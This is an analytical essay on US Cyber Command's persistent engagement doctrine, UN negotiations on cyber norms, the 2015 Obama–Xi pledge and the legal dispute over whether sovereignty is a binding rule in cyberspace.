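Goldman led the team that wrote the 2018 vision. According to the contributor notes in *Cyberspace and Instability* (Chesney, Shires and Smeets, 2023), she ran a joint Cyber Command and NSA staff group from 2014 to 2018 and then advised the State Department's director of policy planning on cyber issues for a year. She was a strategist at Cyber Command when the book came out. Harknett, a professor at the University of Cincinnati, had been the first scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command and the NSA. Officials consulted him on the doctrine's core concepts and on cyber legislation in Congress. Fischerkeller works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research center, and has spent more than 20 years supporting the Pentagon and its military commands.

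So the book provides a theory for a doctrine that one of its authors helped write and another helped shape. The timing also suited Cyber Command. Schneider (2019), in *Persistent Engagement*, connects the vision's release to the command's new independence as a unified command, which fits Jon Lindsay's comparison with the early Air Force.

None of this makes the theory wrong, and people without a stake in it accept much of it. Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who became one of the doctrine's main critics, wrote in *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* that the vision accurately diagnosed the state of cyber conflict. Perkovich, of the Carnegie Endowment, also found the diagnosis persuasive but considered the policy advice the book's weak part.

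The argument becomes advocacy when it moves from that diagnosis to calling for more American operations. Perkovich pointed to a sentence near the end of the book arguing that detailed indictments of foreign hackers should make policymakers comfortable with countermeasures. In his reading, the authors believe that Washington has been too inhibited and want to build up customary law partly to justify more vigorous operations. *A Cyber Persistence Way to Norms* (Fischerkeller, 2022) argued that persistence could build momentum for new customary rules.

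Officials' confidence in indictments is hard to reconcile with their argument that attribution is too weak to verify a treaty. If the evidence against foreign hackers is good enough to justify hacking back, it should be good enough to enforce at least some agreements. The standards differ somewhat, since a government that retaliates has to convince only itself, while one that accuses a treaty partner has to convince the other members. But officials who consider attribution too weak for a treaty and strong enough for countermeasures should explain why.

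The doctrine also affects which parts of the American government shape international cyber norms. Lawfare's *Initiative Persistence and the Consequence for Cyber Norms* discusses this in a reply to the scholar Herb Lin, who had considered what would happen to norms if other powers copied the American approach. The State Department was leading the effort to negotiate norms, but if norms come mainly from conduct, Cyber Command gains a large part in making them, even if it never lobbies against a treaty.

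### Escalation and the missing measures

Healey objected in 2018 that the vision did not acknowledge that the strategy might fail. Years of operations in the systems of other countries, including friendly ones, would increase the chance of miscalculation and make mistakes more damaging.

Healey and Caudill (2020) argued in *Success of Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace* that Cyber Command had to create enough friction to moderate its adversaries' behavior, but not so much that they attacked more. They thought this required steady leadership, a trained force, clear signals, the trust of partners and good coordination among departments. The United States had perhaps the first two. Signaling worried them most, because hackers hide their operations and because espionage and preparation for attack look alike. When they wrote, the Pentagon had no direct contact with the Chinese or Russian militaries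 that could clear up a misunderstanding. Russia and China also could not be confident that American pressure would stop if they behaved better.

The Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022) also argued that the American approach might give other cyber powers no incentive to avoid accidents in their own campaigns. HCSS, a Dutch research institute, published a harsher critique that predicted new forms of retaliation and a faster spread of offensive capabilities. The critique was written partly for an American commission on cyber strategy.

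When Chatham House reviewed persistent engagement, it found no evidence that the strategy had contributed to significant instability, although it also reported that the head of France's cyber command was worried about aggressive American operations. Supporters can fairly say that years of activity have not led to a war, but they cannot show that the doctrine is the reason, since states had mostly avoided escalating to war before 2018 as well.

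Healey and Caudill also asked officials and researchers to track whether the strategy was calming adversaries or provoking them. The National Interest article rejects the premise that success should be measured by changes in the adversary. Fischerkeller and Harknett likewise argue that security comes from holding the initiative. This position is coherent for a commander who wants to know whether his teams are keeping up, but it is a poor defense of the claim that rules will emerge from conduct, because such rules exist only if the adversary's behavior changes.

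### Operations in allied networks

Smeets thought the debate about adversaries had distracted people from the effect on allies. In *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* (2019), he explained that the American military divides cyberspace into blue space, which the United States and its partners protect; red space, which an adversary owns or controls; and gray space, which is everything else. A server in the Netherlands controlled by Russian military intelligence counts as red even though it is in an allied country. Red space therefore grows as adversaries take control of more systems, and an American operation confined to it can still take place on an ally's territory.

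American spies had passed through networks in allied countries for years. Under the new strategy, Cyber Command also wanted to carry out disruptive operations there. Smeets knew of one precedent, in which its operators wiped Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany. They notified the German government in some form but did not ask for its consent, and the Germans were annoyed. Smeets also saw that an adversary such as Russia could take advantage by routing its operations through countries that are close to the United States but do not want American hackers in their networks.

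Smeets himself gave the best reply, which is that an adversary may abandon a server long before two governments finish discussing it. He proposed that allies agree on the rules in advance through memoranda of understanding, which Healey and Caudill called a step in the right direction. Such a memorandum would itself be an explicit limit, and it might make operations easier.

HCSS's *NATO Allies' Offensive Cyber Policy* describes a wider split among NATO members, who had broadly agreed on deterrence, resilience and norms as the response to cyber threats until the American documents of 2018. At the time, most allies were running their cyber commands on a few million a year. Opposition from allies that use the same internet as the United States suggests that the structure of networks does not by itself make the case for persistent engagement.

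### What the operations have achieved

Cyber Command's most visible work abroad is its "hunt forward" missions, in which a team visits a partner country at its government's invitation and searches its networks for intruders. These missions avoid the problem Smeets described because the host consents. One team worked in Estonia from 23 September to 6 November 2020, around the American presidential election. Brigadier General William Hartman, who then led the force responsible, said the mission let the command compare Russian techniques in Estonia with those used in the United States, according to Janes. General Timothy Haugh told senators in April 2024 that teams had deployed 22 times to 17 countries during 2023.

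Such counts measure activity, as does the figure Hartman gave in April 2025, when he was acting head of both Cyber Command and the NSA. According to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), he credited NSPM-13 with a tenfold increase in the command's "ability to execute cyber operations." He did not give a starting number or say what the extra operations had achieved. The only result he quantified came from defensive work on Guam, where he said work with critical infrastructure organizations had reduced the threat they faced by about 25 percent. He did not explain how the command measured that reduction.

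Elections provide slightly better evidence. In 2018, Cyber Command took a Russian troll farm offline around the midterms. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Vladimir Putin had authorized influence operations against the 2020 election too, but they did not see persistent attempts to enter election systems, as they had in 2016. Cyber Command may have deterred such attempts, but better defenses or a change in Russian plans would explain the difference equally well.

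The record of persistent engagement against China is less encouraging. Volt Typhoon kept its footholds in American infrastructure through the strategy's first years, and another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies. Hartman told the senators that China would always continue certain activity. He considered it an advantage that the United States could observe the intrusions and help companies defend against them.

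*Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) reviewed the doctrine after eight years and concluded that disrupting adversaries may burden them but is unlikely to produce long-term stability. Healey had doubted the strategy from the start. Jack Snyder is a political scientist known for a 1984 book on how European general staffs came to favor offensive war plans before 1914. Both work outside the command, so their assessment is a useful check on the command's claims.

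### The doctrine since 2025

Cyber Command still describes itself as "persistently engaged," in a passage that Healey and Snyder quote, but its emphasis has changed. In his 2025 opening statement, Hartman called deterrence essential and promised an "overwhelming response" to attempts to undermine American security. He did not mention norms or tacit bargaining. The theorists had always supported deterrence, but only against armed attack or its equivalent, and had argued that it could not stop intrusions below that level.

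Senator Angus King told Hartman at the same hearing that the United States had no deterrent in cyberspace. He accepted that the command had shown its capabilities in 2018, but complained that adversaries faced no consequences for their intrusions and that the government had no doctrine for imposing any. King was asking for more retaliation than the command was publicly offering, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a hacking agency was pushing politicians further than they wanted to go.

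Hartman said the command had built large language models into its hunt-forward kits and offensive capabilities. In January 2026, General Rudd justified persistent engagement by its effect on an opponent's footholds. The Strategist described Washington's 2026 cyber strategy as normalizing offensive operations. Officials now talk mostly about denying adversaries options and punishing them. If officials no longer expect competition with adversaries to produce rules, persistent engagement offers no substitute for the negotiated limits that the people who devised it thought unsuitable.

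Political leaders can also suspend the doctrine. In March 2025, news organizations reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered Cyber Command to halt operations against Russia while the administration sought better relations with Moscow. The Pentagon denied it. ICDS (2025), an Estonian think tank, noted that the order did not cover the NSA's signals intelligence, although the same officer leads both agencies. Fischerkeller and Harknett had called continuous action an imperative rather than a choice. If the reports were right, the administration treated it as a choice and was willing to give up sabotage and disruption while it continued spying.

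## Treaty proposals and United Nations norms

Governments began discussing limits on cyber operations at the United Nations in 1998, twenty years before Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement. Diplomats ran the talks, and the public documents mostly record what foreign ministries were willing to sign. Researchers have to infer the influence of offensive agencies from legal advice, who sat in the delegations, and what the agreed texts leave out.

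### Russia's 1998 proposal

Russia raised the subject first, in September 1998, when its ambassador to the United Nations, Sergey Lavrov, forwarded a letter and a draft resolution from Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov (Lavrov, 1998, *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*). Ivanov warned of an arms race in "information weapons," whose effects he thought might be comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction.

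Russia's draft only asked other governments for their views, including on how to define an information weapon and whether states should develop legal regimes to prohibit the development, production or use of "particularly dangerous" ones. It also suggested an international center to monitor threats to information systems. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020) describes the draft as a proposal for a cyber arms control treaty, which is a fair account of Russia's aim but not of the text itself.

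Russia's proposal soon became narrower. In October, Russia introduced its text in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. A press summary from the United Nations (1998) mentions legal regimes to secure information systems and fight crime, but no ban on weapons. In the final resolution, the General Assembly asked only about "international principles." It adopted the resolution without a vote, according to *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications*, a UN fact sheet. The wording was now much closer to what Washington could accept. The public record does not show which American department pushed for the change, or whether Russia wanted a text that nobody would oppose.

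Western governments continued to resist a treaty. Broeders and van den Berg (2020) explain in *Governing Cyberspace* that these governments thought existing international law already applied to computer networks and saw no need for special law. They also note the irony that in 1998 Russia feared the kind of information operations for which it later became known.

### The Pentagon's lawyers in 1999

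The Department of Defense's *An Assessment of International Legal Issues in Information Operations* (1999) is the best public evidence of what the American military thought. "Information operations" was a broad term that covered hacking, jamming, deception and propaganda. The department's general counsel finished the study in May and released it in November. Nextgov's *Pentagon labels computer morphing a war crime* (1999) led with one of its more unusual conclusions, that faking a video of an enemy head of state telling his troops about a ceasefire could be a war crime.

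The lawyers saw "no particularly good reason" for the United States to support negotiations on new treaty obligations in most of the relevant areas of law. They made an exception for agreements on criminal cooperation, such as extradition, and thought a treaty against "information terrorism" might be worth exploring. They also found no "show-stoppers" in existing international law for the operations the Pentagon was then considering. If existing law already allowed those operations, a new treaty was unlikely to give the military more freedom and might restrict it.

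Lawyers from the NSA's general counsel's office contributed to this advice. The general counsel's office thanked them in the acknowledgments, along with lawyers from the military services and the Defense Information Systems Agency. The Department of Defense repeated the credit in a second edition that November. Nothing shows which passages the NSA's lawyers wrote or changed.

The study left the question of limits open, however, saying that the United States had not yet decided where its long-term interests lay. Hacking was relatively cheap, limited both collateral damage and American losses, and depended much less than ordinary weapons on bases near the enemy. But the United States depended more on computers than any other country, so it had the most to lose from attacks on them. The lawyers asked whether a ban on certain operations might serve the country best, if negotiators could make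 it effective. They doubted that anyone would be keen to negotiate one, since officials could not agree on what "information warfare" meant.

The lawyers also considered how early events shape law. After aircraft showed their military value in the First World War, governments treated unauthorized flights as serious violations of sovereignty. The first satellites seemed harmless, and governments soon accepted that satellites could pass over any country. The lawyers expected the law on hacking to depend similarly on the first incidents that alarmed people, and they advised national leaders to consider this when deciding whether to use the new techniques.

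One recommendation looks more like an attempt to protect the agency's freedom to act. The United States was urging other countries to pass laws against computer crime, and the lawyers wanted those laws to exempt American forces stationed there. They feared that commanders would otherwise have to cancel some operations or run them from elsewhere.

The assessment does not clearly prove influence, because the government had already taken its position. The Department of Defense lawyers reported that the United States considered talks on an information warfare agreement premature and preferred to work on crime and terrorism, and their advice matched what diplomats were already saying. The episode fails the first of the three tests of influence because no department is on record as wanting the treaty that the Pentagon advised against.

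Discussion of the subject continued anyway. In August 1999, more than 60 people from over 40 countries met privately in Geneva to discuss it, according to UNIDIR's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (1999). Russia reintroduced its resolution every year, and from 2005 to 2008 the United States was the only country to vote against it.

### What General Alexander said in 2010

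General Keith Alexander became the first head of Cyber Command in May 2010, while remaining director of the NSA. Two weeks later he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. A Commerce Department employee asked him whether a treaty to limit cyberwarfare, which Russia was promoting at the United Nations, was possible.

In the transcript *U.S. Cybersecurity Policy and the Role of U.S. CYBERCOM*, Alexander (2010) called Russia's proposal for limits on warfare in cyberspace "perhaps, the starting point for international debate," and said the debate would take place "not at my level, but at levels above me." He expected the secretaries of defense and state to consider the proposal and prepare a counterproposal. He did not say that he favored a treaty or name any operation that the United States should give up. His remarks were more cautious than the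 account in Fox News' *Net security chief wants to limit warfare in cyberspace*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story and reported that he had endorsed talks with Russia on such limits, a significant shift in American policy.

Later in the session he said that writing the rules was a job for the State Department, the Justice Department and the White House, with Cyber Command providing technical support. The "rules of the road" he then recommended were largely aimed at people who steal intellectual property or attack through other countries' computers. An officer can support such rules without accepting any limit on his own command.

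Still, if Alexander had wanted to lobby against limits, he could have argued that nobody can verify a cyber treaty, as many American officials believed. He did ask how countries would enforce agreed rules equally and called that "the hard part," but he raised it as a problem to solve. On the other hand, he could be open to debate without giving anything up. The NSA was reportedly helping to sabotage Iranian centrifuges at the time, and nothing he said would have stopped it.

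The White House had also moved before Alexander did. In late 2009 American officials received a Russian delegation led by Vladislav Sherstyuk, a former head of Russia's signals intelligence agency. That year the United States stopped voting against the Russian resolution, and in 2010 it became a co-sponsor. Alexander had run the NSA since 2005, so the president had changed between the years when the United States cast the only vote against the resolution and the year it co-sponsored it, but the NSA director had not. This comparison is about as close as the public record comes to the third test, and it suggests that the White House decided how the United States would negotiate. The comparison is imperfect because the threat had changed too. Alexander mentioned the attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, and a serious break-in to the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008.

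### What the 2015 norms permit and forbid

The talks took place in United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts, small committees of officials who meet behind closed doors and decide by consensus. The group that met in 2004 and 2005 could not agree on a report. Participants in the workshop behind Ruhl and colleagues' paper recalled that members had talked past one another until 2009 while Russia pushed for arms control. A group from 15 states then produced a short report in 2010, and another group accepted in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace.

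The most detailed text, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015), came from 20 states and recommended eleven voluntary norms. Five of them are most directly relevant to the work of an offensive agency.

| Subject | What states should do | What remains open to an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Not intentionally damage it, or impair its service to the public, contrary to their obligations under international law | Spying on it, keeping an unused foothold in it, and attacks that the state considers lawful |
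| Emergency response teams | Not harm another state's authorized teams, and not use their own teams for attacks | Spying on a team without harming its systems |
| Software flaws | Encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share information on available fixes | Keeping flaws that the agency finds or buys |
| Supply chains | Take reasonable steps to keep products trustworthy, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions | Arguing about what is reasonable or harmful |
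| Privacy | Respect UN resolutions on human rights and privacy online | Surveillance that the state considers compatible with those resolutions |

The infrastructure norm is weaker than the summary of the experts' report suggests. In the summary, the experts wrote that a state should not damage critical infrastructure, but the norm itself covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law." They also wrote that norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. A government that considers an attack on an enemy's power grid lawful, for instance during a war, can therefore say that it has respected the norm. The norm has more force in peacetime, because few governments would claim a legal right to black out a city in a country they are not fighting.

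The norm also covers only operations that cause damage or disruption. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that kept access to American infrastructure for years, may never have broken it, because the group did not switch anything off. American operators can use the same gap. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed malware inside Russia's power grid. Such malware would be hard to call a violation as long as it stays unused.

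The experts said only that states should "encourage" responsible reporting of software flaws, which a government can do by protecting researchers who find them and by publishing fixes. The experts did not ask governments to report the zero-days in their own arsenals.

Espionage is almost absent from the United Nations norms because, Ruhl and colleagues explain, member states had decided that it fell outside the First Committee's purview. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2010) mentions reports that states were developing information technologies "as instruments of warfare and intelligence," but the matching passage from 2015 refers only to military purposes. The 2015 group, chaired by a Brazilian diplomat, came closest to limiting surveillance with its privacy norm, which cites two General Assembly resolutions that Brazil and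 Germany had sponsored after the Snowden leaks.

The American government wanted these norms. Grigsby's *The 2015 GGE Report* quotes Politico, which called the agreement a "breakthrough" because it contained norms that the United States had been promoting. Secretary of State John Kerry had presented several of them in a speech in Seoul that May, including those on infrastructure and emergency response teams. The government's offer to give up peacetime attacks on infrastructure suggests that Cyber Command cannot veto limits on sabotage.

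But Kerry's version of the infrastructure norm had no condition about international law, and the version the experts finished in late June did. This is the kind of change between draft and outcome that matters for the second test, and it favored anyone who wanted to keep the option of attacking infrastructure in war. The condition could have come from the Pentagon or from another country. Lawyers might also have added it so that a voluntary norm would not appear to change the laws of war. The group published no summaries of its meetings, so outsiders cannot tell.

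In December 2015, less than six months after a Russian diplomat had joined the consensus on the UN norms, Russian military hackers cut power in Ukraine. Broeders and van den Berg recall that many people wondered why governments did not call this a violation. They quote the researcher Tim Maurer, who called the norms "considered voluntary, defined vaguely, and internalized weakly." No government said that NotPetya, the Russian malware that caused perhaps $10 billion in damage in 2017, broke international law either. Governments that want to keep the option of using such methods have a reason to stay quiet, but they may also have wanted to avoid a confrontation over Ukraine.

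### Who sat in the delegations

According to the United Nations' list of experts, seven of the 15 states in the 2010 group, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, sent foreign ministry officials as their experts. The Chinese and Israeli officials came from departments that deal with arms control. The American was Michele Markoff, a senior adviser at the State Department, and the Russian was Andrey Krutskikh, who also chaired the group.

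Brazil, Qatar and South Africa instead sent people from their defense ministries, and Estonia sent a professor. France, India, Italy and Britain sent people from bodies responsible for protecting networks. Britain's representative came from CESG, the defensive arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Britain is therefore the clearest case of an agency with offensive hackers taking part directly, though it was represented by the part of the agency that had reason to want fewer attacks.

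Foreign ministries were also prominent later. The opening entries in the United Nations' *List of members of the Group of Government Experts* for 2013 include officials from the foreign ministries of Argentina, Australia, Belarus, Canada and China. Its *List of members of the Group of Governmental Experts* for 2015 includes diplomats from Belarus and Brazil, as well as China's coordinator for cyber affairs.

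These lists are weak evidence that the agencies stayed out of the talks. Diplomats negotiate on instructions from their capitals, and in Washington the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies help write those instructions. The NSA could therefore have had a phrase removed without sending anyone to Geneva. The lists do make it less likely that intelligence officers improvised the compromises themselves, which matters because consensus groups do much of their work in the meetings themselves.

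### The 2017 breakdown and the permanent mechanism

The next group, which had grown to 25 states, failed to reach agreement in 2017. Relations among the great powers had worsened since 2015. According to Ruhl and colleagues, the members disagreed about whether the laws of war apply to cyberspace, whether a state may act in self-defense against a cyberattack, and whether it may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may commit in response to another state's violation. Cuba and Russia particularly opposed the idea that a state could respond to a cyberattack by other means, such as force or sanctions.

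The American delegation wanted the report to confirm the laws of war, which restrict attacks, and the rights of self-defense and countermeasures, which permit them. Both suited the State Department's lawyers, and the permissions also suited Cyber Command because they would help justify its operations against foreign hackers. Even with better records, it would therefore be hard to tell whether a hacking agency had influenced the American position. Each side accused the other, with some justification, of wanting freedom to act as it liked. Cuba objected that the text would turn cyberspace into a theater of military operations, and Markoff complained afterward that some governments seemed to believe they could act there without any limits.

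In 2018 the General Assembly approved two rival processes. The United States sponsored another expert group, and Russia sponsored an Open-Ended Working Group that any member state could join. Many countries voted for both. Almost 100 states took part in the open group's early discussions. Ruhl and colleagues reported concern that Russia would use the group to rewrite the 2015 norms. Western governments also worried about attempts to add propaganda and fake news to the discussions, which could lead to international regulation of what people say online.

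Both groups reached consensus in 2021, the open one in March and the expert one in May, and the feared conflict between them did not occur. All member states now supported the eleven norms, and the experts added guidance on how to follow them. The experts also recognized that the laws of war apply to cyber operations in armed conflict, an issue on which the previous group had failed to agree. They cited hospitals, which had come under attack during the pandemic, as an example of infrastructure that states should protect. Neither group proposed restricting espionage or requiring governments to give up their zero-days.

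A second open group, under the Singaporean diplomat Burhan Gafoor, met from 2021 to 2025. It set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact in a crisis, which may be more useful than some of the norms. In July 2025 it agreed to replace itself with a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. Under the plan, the mechanism would hold an organizational session by the end of March 2026, then meet annually in plenary, work in smaller thematic groups, and hold a review conference every five years.

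The mechanism gives supporters of limits a permanent place to argue, so they no longer have to win a new mandate every few years. But its decisions require consensus, so any state can block a proposal, and an agency that wants to stop a new limit only has to persuade its own government. Observers will learn little about the agencies from a blocked proposal, because any of nearly 200 governments may have objected for its own reasons.

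### The Obama–Xi pledge

The best-known bilateral limit is the Obama–Xi promise of September 2015. Each government agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. An agency could still hack a foreign company to learn about its weapons, its customers or its dealings with a government.

The pledge required American agencies to give up almost nothing. In January 2014, after the Snowden leaks, Obama had already issued a directive barring them from collecting trade secrets to benefit American companies. The NSA did break into companies, including the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei, but said it did so for national security. The United States was therefore asking China to accept a distinction between commercial and national security spying that American officials had drawn to fit their own practice.

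The White House did not seek a ban on stealing government records for intelligence. Earlier in 2015, the government had discovered that hackers had stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said that the United States would have done the same given the chance. The agencies probably would have opposed a ban, but the president also had little reason to seek one, because he relied on the intelligence that such operations produce.

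The evidence on Chinese compliance is mixed. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it believed operated from China. It counted 60 active break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in about mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Xi was reorganizing the Chinese military and fighting corruption within it, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. The United States had also indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the drop may have occurred because hackers became more careful.

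The restraint did not last. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempted break-ins at American technology and drug companies within days of the pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with working with the Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets for years from companies around the world. By then the two governments were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from keeping the promise.

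Fischerkeller and Harknett used the continued theft to argue that explicit agreements do not work in cyberspace. But the pledge may have helped keep theft down for a year or two while Washington was ready to impose sanctions, and it gave American officials a standard to cite when the theft resumed. They could cite it convincingly because their own agencies had little trouble complying.

Chinese security officials helped negotiate the agreement. Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's police and security services for the Communist Party, came to Washington about two weeks before Xi to settle the issue. His delegation included officials from the Ministry of State Security, which would have to follow the limit and whose contractors later did much of the hacking that broke it. The ministry may never have expected to comply, or it may equally have accepted an order from Xi that he later stopped enforcing.

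### Russia and China

A government with powerful hacking agencies can still support a treaty. Russia has campaigned for binding rules since 1998, while its services have attacked power grids, elections and software suppliers. *Common Ground*, an article on cooperation among Russia, the United States and NATO, noted this combination of strong capabilities and public calls for norms. In June 2013, the United States and Russia reached an accord that the article calls modest. It set up a hotline and other channels for discussing cyber incidents but placed no limits on operations.

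China has a similar record, although it has usually put less emphasis on a treaty. It joined Russia and several Central Asian states in proposing a voluntary international code of conduct in 2011 and again in 2015. The 2011 version included a promise not to spread "information weapons." The sponsors dropped that phrase in 2015 but kept the provisions that stress each state's control over information inside its borders.

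Veterans of the security services led Russia's campaign for international rules, and they knew about Russian hacking. Sherstyuk, who headed the delegation to Washington in 2009, had run the country's signals intelligence agency before moving to the Security Council, which coordinates Russian security policy. Nikolai Patrushev, a former director of the FSB, was secretary of that council when Russia presented a draft convention to foreign security officials in Yekaterinburg in 2011. One explanation, that diplomats in Moscow and Beijing campaign for rules that the services ignore, therefore seems too simple for Russia.

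Russian officials may have expected the treaty to help them. They define information security broadly, so that it covers hostile news and political messages as well as malware. An agreement using that definition would support the FSB's surveillance and censorship at home and make American support for dissidents look unlawful. It could also restrain a stronger rival. Department of Defense lawyers predicted in 1999 that countries without a new military capability would want to ban it if they expected a few rich states to dominate its use. Russia already had cyber capabilities in 1998, but it was poor and had good reason to fear American technology.

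The treaty also might not have restricted the Russian services much, because nobody could have verified compliance. Moscow had already broken another treaty that lacked verification, the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia's attack on Ukraine's power grid so soon after the 2015 norms suggests that its services did not feel very constrained by what its diplomats had agreed to.

American agencies work under closer scrutiny because Congress, government lawyers, reporters and leakers can expose a violation, though they do not always do so. In 1999, the Pentagon's lawyers assumed that an operation's legality would affect whether commanders ordered it, and they worried even about the computer crime laws of countries that hosted American troops. An agency that expects to obey a treaty has more reason to oppose it than one that expects to cheat. American resistance to binding rules may partly reflect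 how seriously American officials take them. Russian support for such rules does not show that Russia's services have less power at home or are more willing to stop their operations.

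## The legal dispute over sovereignty in cyberspace

Suppose Cyber Command finds Islamic State propaganda on a rented server in a country at peace with the United States. Its operators break in without asking the host government and overwrite the files. The server still works, and nobody gets hurt. Diplomats at the United Nations have agreed that existing international law applies to cyberspace, but they have not agreed on whether it forbids an operation like this one.

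Breaking into a computer in another state and overwriting its files does not violate the two clearest prohibitions in international law. The UN Charter bans the use of force, which for hacking generally means causing the kind of harm a bomb would. Customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do from a sense of legal duty, bans coercive intervention in another state's core affairs, such as its elections. The operation may still violate sovereignty, a state's supreme authority over its own territory, if respect for sovereignty is a binding rule. The state hosting the computer could then demand reparation. If sovereignty is only a principle behind the other two prohibitions, the operation is lawful because it involves neither force nor coercion.

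Most operations by offensive cyber agencies fall into this gap, and a binding rule would be hard for them to work around. A state may take countermeasures only against a government that has violated its rights. A country where terrorists have rented a server has usually done nothing wrong, so the agency would often have to get that country's consent or leave the server alone.

### The Tallinn Manual and the Pentagon's lawyers

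The dispute became public in February 2017 with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to hacking. Michael Schmitt directed the project, and a group of legal experts wrote the manual at the invitation of the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia. Schmitt and Vihul (2017) report in *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that the experts unanimously accepted a rule against cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty.

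Gary Corn, then Cyber Command's senior lawyer, objected in a blog post soon afterward. He made the full case later that year in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, written with Robert Taylor, who had recently been the Defense Department's principal deputy general counsel. The paper concluded that sovereignty "is a principle, not a rule." Corn and Taylor said the views were their own, but the Pentagon had already taken a similar position internally. In January 2017, the day before Donald Trump's first inauguration, the outgoing general counsel, Jennifer O'Connor, signed a memorandum on the law of military cyber operations. Scholars who later cited it describe it as finding that international law left operations short of force or intervention largely unregulated. It is not publicly known whether Corn influenced the memorandum or followed it.

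This was a change from the Pentagon's 1999 legal assessment, which, as Schmitt and Vihul point out, accepted that some cyber operations might violate another state's sovereignty. Cyber Command did not exist in 1999. By 2017 it was attacking Islamic State networks, and its lawyers had to decide whether it could reach servers in third countries. The timing suggests that operational needs influenced the legal position, although the later lawyers had also seen many more intrusions draw no legal protest.

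### The arguments on each side

Corn and Taylor start from the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which an international court held that nobody may presume restrictions on a state's independence. Anyone who claims that international law prohibits an operation therefore has to prove it, and they found too little evidence that states treat sovereignty as a separate rule. They also compare hacking to espionage, which states outlaw at home but international law does not prohibit as such.

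Corn and Taylor also argue that states adapt sovereignty to each domain and have yet to do so for cyberspace. They infer this from differences in the existing rules. The Pentagon's lawyers had noted in 1999 that aircraft need permission to cross a border but satellites do not, and Corn and Taylor add that ships may often pass through territorial waters without permission.

The aircraft example also supports the other side, because states did turn sovereignty into a strict rule for aircraft. Servers are on land, and one government's agents generally may not carry out official business on another's territory without its consent. The comparison with espionage is stronger for operations that only copy files than for those that overwrite them.

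The best-known precedent for treating sovereignty as a binding rule is the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. After mines damaged British warships off Albania, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, and the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Corn and Taylor argue that this and later cases involved a substantial military presence, control of territory or violence, far more than an intrusion into a computer. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that the court has not decided a case about hacking.

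*In Defense of Sovereignty in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* (Phil Spector, 2017) notes that critics of the rule also tend to point out that the UN Charter mentions a state's territorial integrity only to ban the threat or use of force against it. Spector, one of the manual's experts, was defending the rule, which rests on customary law and so does not need to be stated in the Charter.

Even the Tallinn experts could not have given a clear answer about the overwritten files. They accepted that an operation could violate sovereignty by causing physical damage or interfering with government functions, and they treated a computer's loss of function much the same way. They did not agree on whether changing data without any of these effects would violate sovereignty.

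The two sides differ mainly on what to assume when the evidence is inconclusive. Schmitt and his colleagues start from a general rule about territory and expect anyone who wants an exception for computers to show that states have accepted one. Corn and Taylor start from freedom of action, so they think unsettled law leaves an agency free to operate. In their view, a Pentagon lawyer who reports that the law is unsettled has nearly approved the operation.

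### Britain in 2018 and the Pentagon in 2020

Britain's government was the first to adopt the permissive view openly. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (2018), Attorney General Jeremy Wright acknowledged that sovereignty is fundamental but said that it implied no specific rule for cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention. He was the first British minister to put the government's view on record. Corn and the law professor Eric Jensen welcomed the speech in Just Security.

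Wright also defended Britain's National Offensive Cyber Programme, which the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ had set up, according to the Law Gazette. He departed from the usual view that a state must give notice before taking countermeasures, arguing that a warning might expose "highly sensitive capabilities." An agency would make this argument to protect its access, and GCHQ may well have made it, but Wright did not say who had advised him.

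In *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022), a later attorney general, Suella Braverman, kept Wright's view that there is no separate sovereignty rule but gave more examples of coercive intervention, including disruption of energy supplies and medical care. This position lets Britain call serious attacks on itself unlawful without accepting a rule that would restrict its own quieter operations.

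The most detailed American statement is *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (Ney, 2020), a speech the Defense Department's general counsel gave at Cyber Command's annual legal conference in March 2020. Ney said the department had not found enough consistent state practice, followed from a sense of legal duty, to conclude that customary law generally prohibits non-consensual cyber operations that fall short of a use of force or a prohibited intervention. He said this view "shares similarities" with Britain's, but he also called the law unsettled and told lawyers to take sovereignty into account. He rejected only the claim that every infringement of sovereignty is unlawful, and the Tallinn experts had not made that claim.

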